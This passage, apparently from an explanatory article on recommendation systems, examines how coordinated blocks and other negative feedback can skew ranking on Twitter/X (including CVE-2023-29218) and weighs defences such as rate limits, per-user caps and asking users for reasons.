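*CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classes the loss of reputation as a denial of service, a term more often used for attacks that knock websites offline. It also records that people exploited the weakness in March and April 2023. Twitter released the code only at the end of March, so if the dates are right, some groups were probably using the tactic before they could see in the code why it worked. The entry doesn't name a victim or estimate how much reach anyone lost.

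Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, responded, "Million dollar bounty if convicted", and the news site CyberScoop found it unclear what he meant by "convicted". Twitter formally stated that it had deliberately allowed unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports to affect ranking. Mitre added this statement to the entry in June 2023 and marked the weakness as disputed.

Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, had made a reasonable case for Twitter to take negative feedback seriously. But a user's feedback can improve her own feed without lowering an account's reach in everyone else's. Twitter's mistake was to add up individual users' negative feedback and apply the result to all users.

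A group could skew an account's rate of negative feedback with little effort. Suppose 10,000 people see the account's posts and 10 of them object, a rate of 0.1%. If 200 coordinated accounts then block it, the rate rises about twentyfold, to roughly 2.1%. The rate alone would then suggest that ordinary readers widely dislike the account.

X announced that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most fixed rules from the system whose code it released in May 2026. The scoring steps in the documentation don't include a site-wide reputation. The ranking formula uses the predicted chance that each viewer will object to a post, so a group's reports don't subtract a set amount from the post's score for everyone else.

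A group might still do damage through other parts of the system. X has a separate set of visibility checks, and JOPR found that a post faces 26 more of them when the viewer doesn't follow its author. Some rely on spam detectors set to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. X can therefore drop a post from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it. JOPR could not rule out that coordinated reports affect moderation or safety systems. If they did trigger one of these checks, the target might reach fewer new readers without existing readers noticing.

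In August 2026 X began testing a tool that lets users check whether it has restricted their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their posts…*). The tool shows labels that might limit the visibility of an account or post, according to X's statement in Social Media Today. Mick reports that some automatic spam labels last 30 days. The tool partly answers the complaint that users have no recourse, since people can't contest a restriction they don't know about. But it may show no label if the ranking model has only learned to predict more objections to someone's posts.

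Outsiders also can't easily check whether it has learned this. Earlier in 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called X's published code a "redacted" version of its algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added the visibility code, but an outsider would still need the live model's trained parameters or a controlled experiment on the site to find out how a wave of blocks changes predictions for everyone else.

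### Defences and what they cost

These cases involve four different errors, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

| Error | Example | Usual defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press meant something else | Superhiders | Give that person's presses less weight | Her sincere objections count for less too |
| The model applied a signal too broadly | Diet adverts for someone in recovery | Ask for a reason or a narrower topic | More effort, so fewer answers |
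| A few people supply most of the presses | The 5% who did 85% of the hiding | Cap each person's influence on the shared model | Less feedback to learn from |
| A group presses to harm someone | Coordinated blocks on Twitter | Rate limits; ignoring reactions from outside the home feed | Some genuine objections don't count |

Rate limits can restrict legitimate users and still miss an attack. A burst of presses might come from a superhider, from an attacker, or from the woman in Trattner's example clearing two weeks of illness videos out of her feed. The test accounts that got the best results on YouTube pressed "Not interested" up to 40 times in one session. A limit of ten a day would have slowed them considerably, but 200 hostile accounts that pressed once each would have stayed within it.

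X doesn't count negative reactions from outside the home feed towards ranking. This rule is better aimed at organised groups, but it also excludes sincere and possibly urgent reports, such as those from people who open a link a friend sent to warn them about a scam. X can still act on these reports through moderation, but the ranking model won't learn from them.

Capping each person's influence limits how much unrepresentative users can skew the shared model. In the earlier example of missing feedback, ten people made 1,000 presses and ninety others made 90, so the ten supplied 92% of the evidence. If the company counted at most ten presses from each person, the ten would supply 100 out of 190, or 53%. But the cap would also discard 900 of the 1,090 presses, a serious loss when engineers already have too few. If the company instead gave each of the heavy users' presses a tenth of the normal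 weight, a fussy user's careful objection would count for less than someone else's accidental press.

Asking users for a reason deals more directly with feedback whose meaning or scope the system misreads. A superhider could have answered "I've already read this", and the person in recovery could have rejected posts about diets without rejecting posts about food. But Mozilla's volunteers gave about twice as much feedback when a one-click button was available, so an extra step would probably reduce the amount of feedback. An optional question, asked after the press has registered, should reduce it less. Asking for a reason offers little protection against hostile groups, because their members can choose whichever reason does the most harm.

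Companies could avoid some of these trade-offs by applying each button press at full strength in the user's own feed and limiting its effect on everyone else's. The woman with the illness videos could then press the button 40 times in an evening with full effect, while a hostile group would mostly change its own members' feeds. People who never press the button would get worse recommendations, because the model improves them partly by learning from others' objections. This wouldn't have helped the superhiders, because their own feeds were losing posts they liked. They needed a separate button for marking a post as read.
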